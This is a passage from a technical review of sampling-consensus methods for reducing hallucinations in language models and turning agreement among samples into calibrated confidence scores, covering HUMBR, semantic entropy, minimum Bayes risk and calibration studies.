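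Soetedjo and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries of 50 articles, with three raters for each. On a five-point scale for factuality, the ordinary summaries scored 4.79, consensus alone 4.74 and consensus combined with FENICE 4.87. Nearly all scores were close to the maximum, so these differences are weak evidence for any ranking. Consensus alone scored slightly higher than the ordinary summaries on informativeness (4.31 against 4.19), so it did not appear to lose detail.

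### Meta's system for legal text

Meta uses consensus to draft interpretations of regulations for its engineers, as Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*. The method, HUMBR, chooses a whole response by MBR decoding. Its utility is a weighted sum of two similarities:

u = α · (similarity in meaning) + (1 − α) · (overlap in wording), with α around 0.6.

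The first part compares numerical representations of the two texts, and the second, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. If the best candidate's average similarity to the others is below a threshold τ, the system abstains.

The wording part is supposed to protect precise legal language, but it gives little weight to a single number. If two 50-word clauses differ only in that one says 24 hours and the other says 72, their ROUGE-L score is 0.98. The mismatch lowers the utility by only 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, plus any reduction from the first part. Translation metrics were similarly insensitive to errors in numbers and names.

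Fang and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that the system confidently returns a false answer. With K models, M samples from each, an average error rate μ and a correlation ρ between the errors of samples from the same model,

chance of failure ≤ exp(−2 · N · (τ − μ)²), where N = KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

N is the effective number of independent samples. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, N cannot exceed eight no matter how many samples we draw, so adding models helps more than adding samples.

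Fang and colleagues consider four models with four samples each, an error rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7. They calculate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ if all errors are independent and 10⁻⁴ if ρ is 0.5. These figures come from a more exact calculation than the simple bound, which gives a looser figure of about 10⁻² when ρ is 0.5.

Both calculations assume that different models make errors independently, but Kim and colleagues measured shared errors across hundreds of models. Suppose that on 1% of questions, all four models have learned the same misconception and each sample repeats it with probability 0.9. The average error rate could stay almost the same, but at least 12 of the 16 samples will be wrong on nearly all of those questions. The system then fails about 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as calculated, and drawing more samples won't help.

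The bound also treats τ as the share of samples that must agree, whereas the system applies it to an average similarity score. Two clauses can have a similarity well above 0.8 even if they differ on the deadline, the only point that matters. A separate proof that the method finds the truth assumes that correct answers cluster together and false ones do not. Under that assumption, even a small cluster of correct answers would win, but the assumption excludes false answers that cluster together, which are the errors consensus can't remove.

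In public tests, Fang and colleagues drew four samples each from Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and turned abstention off. On *TruthfulQA*, 80.3% of HUMBR's answers were both true and informative, compared with 76.5% for universal self-consistency and 69.5% for greedy decoding. Refusals cannot explain this gain because they count as uninformative. The result also shows that consensus can help on questions about misconceptions when most samples avoid the misconception.

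The paper's claim that HUMBR is near-optimal may be too strong. It is based on an "oracle" with access to the reference answers, which scored only 81.5%. This oracle selected the candidate whose characters best matched the reference. That candidate isn't necessarily true, so the best possible choice could score higher.

On five LegalBench tasks that involve classifying contract clauses, balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 50.2% with HUMBR and 36.5% with universal self-consistency. This is weak evidence about long answers, because the prompt that Fang and colleagues print for one of these tasks requires a one-word answer, and HUMBR is close to a majority vote when answers are one word long.

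### Results from production

The production results come from Meta's own evaluation. HUMBR drew 16 responses from four models, and two legal experts compared its drafts with others without knowing the source of each. They preferred HUMBR's draft to a human one in 30 cases and the human one in 7. Compared with universal self-consistency, they preferred HUMBR's draft in 17 cases and the alternative in 2. Meta counted only the cases where both experts agreed, which probably removed many close calls and made the margins look wider.

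| Share of drafts, by main fault | Human | HUMBR |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Misses key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Contains uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |

The largest difference was in missing sections, and it comes at least partly from the test's design. The experts saw isolated pieces of each interpretation. Human drafters had defined terms once for the whole document, as their protocol required, so a piece could look incomplete when the definition was elsewhere. HUMBR repeated the definitions each time.

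Uncited references, the category closest to invented content, were twice as common in HUMBR's drafts as in the human drafts. Fang and colleagues say that many were numbers the model had calculated from the source. They did not compare HUMBR with a single response from one of the four models, so we can't tell how much of its advantage over human drafters came from consensus.

### How much of the gain is truth?

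Ghosh and colleagues report counts of both true and false facts for their biographies, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much of the drop in false facts came from shorter answers alone. With the three-response threshold, Qwen's false facts fell from 8.2 to 2.5 per person and its true facts from 18.6 to 14.8. Cutting the original biographies at random until 14.8 true facts remained would have left about 6.5 false ones. Brevity alone explains about 1.7 of the 5.7 false facts removed, or 30%. The rest were removed because the method dropped false facts at a higher rate than true ones.

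With the two-response threshold, the number of true facts did not fall, so the gain didn't come from shorter answers. Some of it came from declining to answer more often. Qwen declined for about 4% more of the people than an average sample did, and the original biographies of those it skipped were only 31% accurate. If those biographies were of ordinary length, skipping them accounts for about 0.8 of the 2.6 false facts removed. Most of the other 1.8 must have been removed from biographies that the system still wrote. Some of these may have been true facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention, since FActScore counts those as unsupported.

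On biographies, most of the measured gain seems to be greater accuracy, and the results on lists of achievements in *Integrative Decoding* support this. The tests on summaries and regulatory drafts measured faithfulness to a source, not truth about the world. Human raters found a much smaller gain on the summaries than the automatic measures showed. These results all come from models released by 2025, and if a newer model invented fewer details, consensus would have fewer to remove.

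## How is agreement turned into a confidence score?

The simplest confidence score is agreement, the share of samples in the leading answer class. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the model's own distribution over answers, so the score estimates how often the model gives an answer, not the chance that the answer is true. Ding found only a weak relationship between the two.

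### How precise is the share?

The standard error of a share p estimated from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). A share of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.13 if it comes from ten samples and about 0.06 if it comes from 50. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94 for ten samples and from 0.67 to 0.89 for 50. Ten samples are therefore hardly enough to distinguish an answer the model gives half the time from one it gives 90% of the time.

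The formula fails when all the samples agree, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A model that gives an answer only 74% of the time will still produce it ten times in a row in about 5% of cases.

The largest share also tends to be too high, because we pick the leading class after seeing the counts and so tend to pick one that was overrepresented by chance. If a model has ten equally likely answers to a question, the leading answer in a batch of ten samples will have an average share of about 0.27, although its true share is 0.10. With two equally likely answers, the average leading share is 0.62 for ten samples and 0.56 for fifty, instead of 0.50. If the true shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the bias almost disappears.

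The bias is largest when the model is least sure, and it makes those answers look more certain than they are. One remedy is to pick the most common answer from one batch of samples and measure its share in a second batch.

Grouping different wordings of an answer also reduces the number of samples needed to identify the leading class. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a bound in which that number depends on how far the class's probability is above one half. If grouping raises the leading probability from 0.55 to 0.75, the distance grows fivefold and the required number of samples falls by a factor of 25.

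The same paper also uses the *margin*, the gap between the two largest shares, as a score. The table compares these scores with two others for ten samples.

| How ten samples split | Leading share | Margin | Distinct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.94 |

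### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when every sample gives the same answer, and it grows as the samples scatter over more answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature, computed it over meanings instead of strings:

1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1.
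2. Take each answer in turn and compare it with one member of each existing group. A second language model judges whether each of the two answers implies the other, given the question. If both directions hold, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability P of each group.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ P · log P, summed over the groups.

The standard version estimates P from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it works even when only the model's text is available. The two performed about equally well.

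The test in both directions treats a vague answer and a precise one as different, because "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse. This sometimes makes the method flag a correct answer as doubtful. It happened with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, because one model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, biology, general knowledge, search queries and simple math, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and test. The average was 0.691 for entropy computed over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

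In a test on biographies, GPT-4 wrote about 21 people, and the texts were split into 150 claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. If the new answers disagreed with each other or with the claim, the claim got a high entropy. This method worked better than asking the model directly whether a claim was true.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not cover errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions from its training data, and does not guarantee factual answers.

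Entropy also describes the whole set of samples, not the answer the system returns. In the table above, the 5–5 split has lower entropy than the 7–1–1–1 split. If the model's shares were the true odds, the leading answer would be right 50% of the time with the 5–5 split and 70% of the time with the 7–1–1–1 split, so entropy would rank the two questions in the wrong order.

Small samples make agreement look stronger than it is, whether it is measured by entropy or by the leading share. According to *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), entropy computed from observed shares is too low on average, by roughly (r − 1)/(2n) for r possible answers and n samples, when n is large. With ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30, but ten samples give 1.77 on average. This shortfall of 0.53 is larger than the 0.45 given by the formula.

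*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed that discrete semantic entropy is too low at practical sample sizes and proposed a correction that also made the entropy score better at detecting wrong answers. An estimate of how many distinct answers the model could give, including those not yet sampled, did better than many scores that are more complicated. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so no correction can remove the bias in every case.

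### The score that matches the decision

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) starts from a different objection to semantic entropy. Suppose a model is certain of an answer but mentions a different supporting fact in each sample. Few of the samples imply each other, so semantic entropy is high, just as it would be if the model were completely uncertain of the answer.

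Their solution is to begin with what the user values, expressed as a utility function like the one in MBR decoding. If we turn the utility into a loss r, the uncertainty about a prompt x is the smallest expected loss that any candidate h can achieve:

R(x) = the minimum over h of Σ p(y | x) · r(h, y), summed over all outputs y.

This is the *minimum achievable Bayes risk*. MBR decoding returns the candidate that achieves it, so one calculation gives both the answer and its uncertainty. In the example with supporting facts, a utility that compares only the answers gives a risk of zero.

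Several familiar measures follow from particular losses. If the loss is 0 for the right answer class and 1 for any other, the smallest risk is one minus the probability of the leading class, so the agreement share is the matching score for a majority vote. If the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error, the smallest risk is the variance. Entropy is the smallest risk for a system that reports a probability for every possible answer and is scored with a logarithmic loss. That task differs from returning one answer, which is why entropy misranked the two questions above.

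The score also has to match how the system picks its answer. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and each answer is correct with exactly that probability. A majority vote over many samples then has a 0.8 chance of being right. A single random sample has only a 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 chance, so reporting 0.8 for it would be overconfident.

### Calibration without a line between right and wrong

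Ordinary calibration needs every answer to be either right or wrong. Wang and Holmes instead call a model calibrated if the utility it expects equals the utility that users actually get. To test this, we group questions by their predicted risk s and compute f(s), the average loss that the returned answers incur when we compare them with the real references. The generalized calibration error is

ECE = the average of |f(s) − s| over all questions.

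If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, s is one minus the agreement share and f(s) is the error rate. Their difference is then the gap between agreement and accuracy, so the formula reduces to the ordinary expected calibration error.

The general version handles answers that deserve partial credit, as in the bridge example, where half credit gave 1932 an expected utility of 0.65. Suppose 100 answers each have an expected utility of 0.65. The score is calibrated if they earn 65 points in total, whether from 65 right answers and 35 that earn nothing, or from 30 right answers and 70 that earn half credit.

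A graded score of 0.65 is therefore not a 65% probability of truth. In the second case, only 30% of the answers are fully right, yet the calibration is perfect. The gap between the score and the probability of truth can be much larger if the utility gives little weight to the fact that matters. If a wrong year lowers the utility by only 0.04 and a model always gives the same wrong year in an otherwise perfect answer, the expected utility is 1 and the actual utility is 0.96. The calibration error is then 0.04, although every answer is false. A user who wants the probability that a statement is true needs a utility that scores only its truth, or has to check how often statements with a given score are true.

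Wang and Holmes used the measure on English-to-Tamil and English-to-Kurdish translation, with a utility based on shared character sequences. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average calibration error of 0.303. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the main text gives averages of 0.104 and 0.083, but the figures in the appendix average to 0.029 and 0.038. On either set of figures, the GPT models were much better at predicting how closely their translations would match the references. Low calibration error doesn't show that the translations were good, since a model can accurately predict a low score.

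They also applied the method to five sets of questions, drawing ten samples per question and using a language model to rate how well two answers agreed. Scores from samples were generally better calibrated than the confidence the models stated when asked, except on *TruthfulQA*. In these tests the system returned one random sample as its answer, so the results don't directly measure the calibration of a majority vote.

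### Risk that more information could remove

Risk can be high because the model lacks information or because the task allows many good outputs that don't resemble each other. Looking something up would help only in the first case.

Wang and Holmes estimate the removable part of the risk for translation by having the model generate extra examples. The model rewords the source sentence four times and translates each new version, and the method adds these pairs to the prompt as if they were real examples. It repeats this several times and measures how much the risk falls, on average, when the system chooses its translation with the extra pairs in the prompt. If the pairs don't change the model's predictions, the removable risk is zero.

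Removable risk can help decide which sentences to translate again with a more expensive prompt, one with 128 real examples instead of four. For both GPT models, choosing the sentences with the highest removable risk gave better translations than choosing at random. Choosing by total risk did not always beat random choice, as one would expect if some of that risk came from sentences having several good translations.

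### Adding the model's token probabilities

Comparing samples ignores the probability that the model gave to each output. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, multiply the two kinds of evidence:

uncertainty = u(h) × average of (1 − similarity between h and each sample).

Here h is the answer the system returns, usually from greedy decoding, and u(h) measures how improbable that string is under the model, for example as 1 − p(h | x). Suppose two answers both have an average dissimilarity of 0.3 to the samples. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, their uncertainties are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

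Vashurin and colleagues present this as a Bayes risk, but it fits the framework less naturally than Wang and Holmes's risk does. The factor u(h) describes the model's uncertainty, not a loss to the user, so the main reason to multiply by it is empirical. The score performed worse when they added the two parts instead.

They measured performance with the *prediction rejection ratio*. A program rejects the most uncertain answers first, up to half of them, and tracks the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 0 means the score is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it orders them perfectly. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

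| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Similarity to samples alone | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Output probability alone | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| Both, with predicted similarity | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

Combining the output's probability with its similarity to the samples helped most in translation and added little to similarity alone in question answering. On summaries, similarity was almost useless for this model, and nearly all of the benefit came from probability. Some version of *CoCoA* also had the best score on all three tasks for the other two main models, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B.

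The method in the last row avoids the extra computation of sampling when answering questions. Vashurin and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the language model's internal activations, an answer's average dissimilarity to sampled answers. Training requires samples, but the correct answers don't need to be known. After training, the system generates only one output per question, and the score is nearly as good as one computed from samples.

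The rejection ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures discrimination, not calibration. The raw scores aren't probabilities, so *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) had to rescale them across a whole dataset to get numbers between 0 and 1. An answer's rescaled score therefore depends partly on which other questions are in the dataset.

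If every sample matches the answer, the second factor is zero, and multiplying by it makes the uncertainty zero too, however low a probability the model assigns to that string. The answer's probability therefore can't help detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. It may also be unreliable for reasoning models. Althoubi found a case where a higher answer probability went with correct answers when a model's reasoning mode was off, but with errors when it was on. Vashurin and colleagues tested only base models.

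### Averaging over several versions of a model

All the scores so far rely on one model's distribution. But different sets of weights, the numbers a model learns, can fit the training data about equally well and still disagree on a new question. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) averages each candidate's expected utility over several such sets.

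Suppose two versions of a model give 1932 as the year with probability 0.9 and 1923 with probability 0.1, and two other versions have these probabilities reversed. About 90% of the samples from any one version would give the same year, no matter how many we drew. Averaged over the four versions, each year has probability 0.5, which shows that the answer depends on chance differences in training. But if all the versions had learned the same false date from the data, averaging would leave the agreement unchanged.

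Daheim and colleagues obtained the versions in two ways. One, which takes less compute, is to train with a method that learns a likely range for each weight, then draw four sets of weights from those ranges. The other is to train the model four times from different random starting points. Each version generates candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest average utility over all the versions. This also works for separate commercial models, because it needs only the text they generate.

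They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B for English–German translation and kept the number of comparisons between candidates equal. Ordinary training followed by MBR decoding scored 19.9 BLEU. Four draws from one training run scored 20.9, and four separate runs scored 21.2. For a smaller German–English model trained from scratch, draws from one run raised the score only from 34.5 to 34.6, while separate runs raised it to 36.0. The gains were larger when the versions' outputs differed more.

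The evidence that averaging reduces invented content is weaker. On an automatic check of whether news summaries were consistent with their articles, ordinary training with MBR decoding scored 27.5. The four ways of averaging scored 26.1, 27.4, 27.5 and 32.9, so only one was clearly better. All four beat a single model from the new training method, which scored 23.6.

Daheim and colleagues also used expected utility to decide when to abstain, so that the system answers only the inputs with the highest scores. On German–English translation, this worked well with randomly sampled candidates, even from one model, and better with several models. It failed completely with beam search and a single model. Beam search returns a few similar, highly probable outputs, so their agreement is a poor measure of how much the model's full distribution varies.

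They compared two scores for deciding when to abstain, the expected utility of the chosen output and the average over all candidates. The average did slightly better. Vashurin and colleagues found the opposite in their tests, where similarity to the returned answer beat the average similarity among all pairs of samples. The theory supports scoring the returned answer, but Wang and Holmes caution that a score with the right meaning won't always rank answers best, especially when the model is badly calibrated.

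## Is agreement calibrated, and when does it stop being so?

Agreement is usually well calibrated when a base model answers a question directly. It tends to be too high after instruction tuning, and it can be too high or too low when a model reasons before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for this and propose a reason why training on single tokens would calibrate whole answers.

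One way to test calibration is to take the total probability of the largest answer class as the model's confidence and compare it with how often that class is right. This test works for any way of grouping outputs into classes, so a model can be calibrated under one grouping and miscalibrated under another.

### Why next-token training could calibrate answers

Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. We could multiply the probability of every string in the largest class by 9/14, or about 0.64, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Confidence would then fall to 0.6. Pretraining minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real text, and this change would reduce that loss by

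0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 per answer.

Whenever a model is miscalibrated in this way, a similar change would improve it. If the model could easily learn that change, it should already have done so during training.

Making the answer "Paris" less likely in all its wordings is difficult because the model writes one token at a time and has to adjust the probabilities of the first token. It can only adjust them by the right amount if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer Paris. This prediction requires only the distribution of the model's own answers, not the right answer.

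Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this argument and conjecture the rest:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment to the largest class, based only on the model's confidence, would lower its loss | Proved |
| If the model can compute its confidence at every point in the output, a small circuit added to the network can make any such adjustment | Proved |
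| If a small circuit can make an adjustment, the model can easily learn it | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker result |

The argument covers only the probability of the largest class. Calibrating the probabilities of all the classes together would require too many different adjustments for a model to learn.

It also applies only to models trained with this loss, on text that resembles the test questions. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, not accurate probabilities, so we have no reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after it. Chain-of-thought reasoning causes a different problem, because a model that needs several steps to solve a question usually can't predict its final answer before it starts.

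Nakkiran and colleagues also use the argument to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly calibrated. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on unseen data starts to rise, because accuracy can still improve, whereas developers of language models generally stop before then.

### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, all with open-ended answers. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for math only, a chain of reasoning. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style.

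Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated because its samples scatter over many answers on questions it tends to get wrong.

Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. One study compared types of tuning using three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the answers people prefer. The preference-trained version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and preference training does not, but the comparison covers only one family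 of models.

Other work also finds that tuning harms calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) describes post-training as a source of overconfidence and notes that scores based on samples are still somewhat overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to state their confidence and found that instruction-tuned versions were significantly worse calibrated than base versions, regardless of the chat format.

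When base models reasoned before answering, they became underconfident on math. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on these easy problems and overconfident on the harder set.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition behind their theory more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a grade-school problem alone, the distribution of final answers the model would give. The original model was well calibrated when the add-on predicted this distribution well. Most of the poor predictions and most of the poor calibration occurred with chain-of-thought prompts. This check doesn't require correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to judge whether to expect calibrated agreement on unlabeled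 questions.

These results apply to unmodified sampling. A lower temperature would raise agreement and could make a calibrated model look overconfident.

Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so it can hide a group on which the model is always wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The set could include 50 questions about popular misconceptions that the model always gets wrong, as long as it is right on about 95% of the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behavior on *TruthfulQA*, because a set of misconceptions does not resemble the training data as a whole.

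### Favorable results from 2024

Some earlier work found that agreement was a better confidence score than the alternatives. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested it on nine sets of reasoning problems with 40 samples per question. For GPT-4, agreement had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.119, while the better of two kinds of stated confidence scored 0.154. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, agreement scored 0.154 and the probability of the output scored 0.252. Three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and the scores stopped improving after 15 to 20.

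Lyu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration, raising Mistral 7B's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.216. But they report that writing an explanation before the answer improves calibration, which seems to contradict the finding that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks it.

Lyu and colleagues' main measure, the Brier score, may explain much of the difference, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose a model that answers directly always has an agreement of 0.4 and is right 40% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. If reasoning raises its agreement to 0.7 and its accuracy to 98%, its calibration error rises to 0.28, but its Brier score improves to about 0.10. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which raises agreement and so would offset some of the underconfidence from reasoning.

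OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported a similar test on short-answer factual questions. Each model was asked each question 100 times, and the test compared how often answers appeared with how often they were right. More frequent answers were more accurate for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency roughly equaled accuracy. When the models were instead asked to state their confidence, they consistently overstated it.

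The o1-preview result shows that a model trained to reason can still have roughly calibrated agreement on factual questions. However, OpenAI grouped answers by matching strings, which can count two wordings of the same answer separately and make its frequency look too low. Some of the close match between frequency and accuracy could therefore come from split votes offsetting overconfidence.

### An audit of GPT-4.1

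Ding found much weaker calibration on hard questions. In that study, 53 students in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each result is based on 50 samples at a temperature of 1.

Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right, where 0 means no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, so the majority answer tended to be right more often when agreement was higher. If half the answers were right and no two questions had the same agreement, a perfect ranking would score about 0.87 rather than 1.

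The table shows two comparisons on GPQA Diamond. Each pair of rows used the same questions.

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority right | ECE | Questions with agreement of at least 0.8 | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
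| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but its answers were no more accurate. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%). On 28% of the questions, every student who tested it got a confidently wrong answer. The problem also appeared outside multiple choice. On AIME, its average agreement was 0.46, but its majority answer was right 17% of the time.

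Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The study doesn't establish this as the cause because it has no base version of GPT-4.1 for comparison.

Chain-of-thought prompts improved calibration here but harmed it in Nakkiran and colleagues' base models. Both results make sense if reasoning raises accuracy more than it raises agreement. GPT-4.1 mini started out overconfident, so its extra accuracy narrowed the gap between agreement and accuracy. The same change would make an already calibrated base model underconfident. Reasoning did less to help agreement rank right answers above wrong ones. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and hardly changed on AIME.

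### How much of the agreement is about the content?

When a model's sampled answers to a multiple-choice question agree, this may partly reflect a preference for a particular letter. To check this, Ding reran 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, although D should be correct a quarter of the time.

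Shuffling also lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A fixed preference for certain letters can't easily explain this, because each letter was the right answer equally often in the original order. Chance may explain some of the drop, since the intervals overlap. The models might also have seen the questions in their published order, or an error in matching the shuffled options to the answer key could have lowered the scores.

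Drawing 50 samples with the answer options in the same order can't show whether an answer depends on that order. Shuffling the options separately for each sample would make any such dependence show up as disagreement between samples.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the smaller model, 0.89 against 0.82, and both were right 48% of the time. The difference in calibration error was in the same direction as before, but 48 questions were too few to confirm it.

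Some of the errors may not be the models' own. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and a wrong key makes a unanimous correct answer look like a confident error. The study also marked an answer wrong when its program couldn't read it, which accounts for many of the confident errors on AIME.

Ding ran an exploratory check on three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question, but couldn't control the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94, an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 0.35. When its agreement was at least 0.8, it was wrong 36% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.24 and an error rate of 20% at that level of agreement. The two models' accuracy differs by only two questions, so the check can't show that Opus, the larger model, is less accurate. The results do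 suggest that a second family of models can also make many errors when agreement is high.

### Newer models and other tests

High agreement can be a reliable sign of a correct answer when a model has nearly mastered a test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five samples for each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. All five of GPT-5's samples agreed on 92.8% of the questions, and its majority answer was right on 99.0%. Even if every wrong majority answer had been unanimous, about 99% of GPT-5's unanimous answers would have been right.

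For the leading models, agreement was a good estimate of the chance that an answer was right. But the study found that these models' wrong answers were typically unanimous, so agreement was a poor guide to which few answers were wrong. A user who only needs a low overall error rate could still accept the unanimous answers.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families on three sets of open-ended questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. It took the most common answer from one batch of samples and used that answer's share of a second batch as a confidence score. In most combinations of model and question set, this score was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated, though not necessarily well calibrated.

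According to their theory, the upward bias in the first batch is largest when answers are nearly tied. A large average difference between the shares in the two batches therefore indicates that a set contains many questions with nearly tied answers.

With few samples, agreement seems to rank reasoning models' answers less well than stated confidence does. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks. The combined score in the table is the average of agreement and stated confidence.

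| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and related fields | Humanities and related fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples did better than using either signal alone over eight. This matters for reasoning models because every extra sample requires another long chain of reasoning. The quality of the ranking also varied a lot within each field. With eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.835 on engineering questions and 0.668 on law. Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, so these figures don't show whether the scores could serve as probabilities.

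### Recalibrating with known answers

When agreement is consistently too high or too low, we can correct it using questions from the same task whose answers we know. A common method is *isotonic regression*, which works like histogram binning except that the corrected confidence never falls as agreement rises. If 60 of 100 answers with agreement 0.8 are right but only 50 of 100 with agreement 0.9 are, both levels get a confidence of 0.55.

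The amount of labeled data limits how precisely we can estimate accuracy at each level of agreement. With 100 labeled answers at one level and an accuracy near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

In *BAS* (2026), isotonic regression typically cut the ECE of several models' raw confidence scores on SimpleQA from 60–90% to a few percent. Most of the gain came from fairly small sets of labeled questions. But corrected scores with a low ECE may still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

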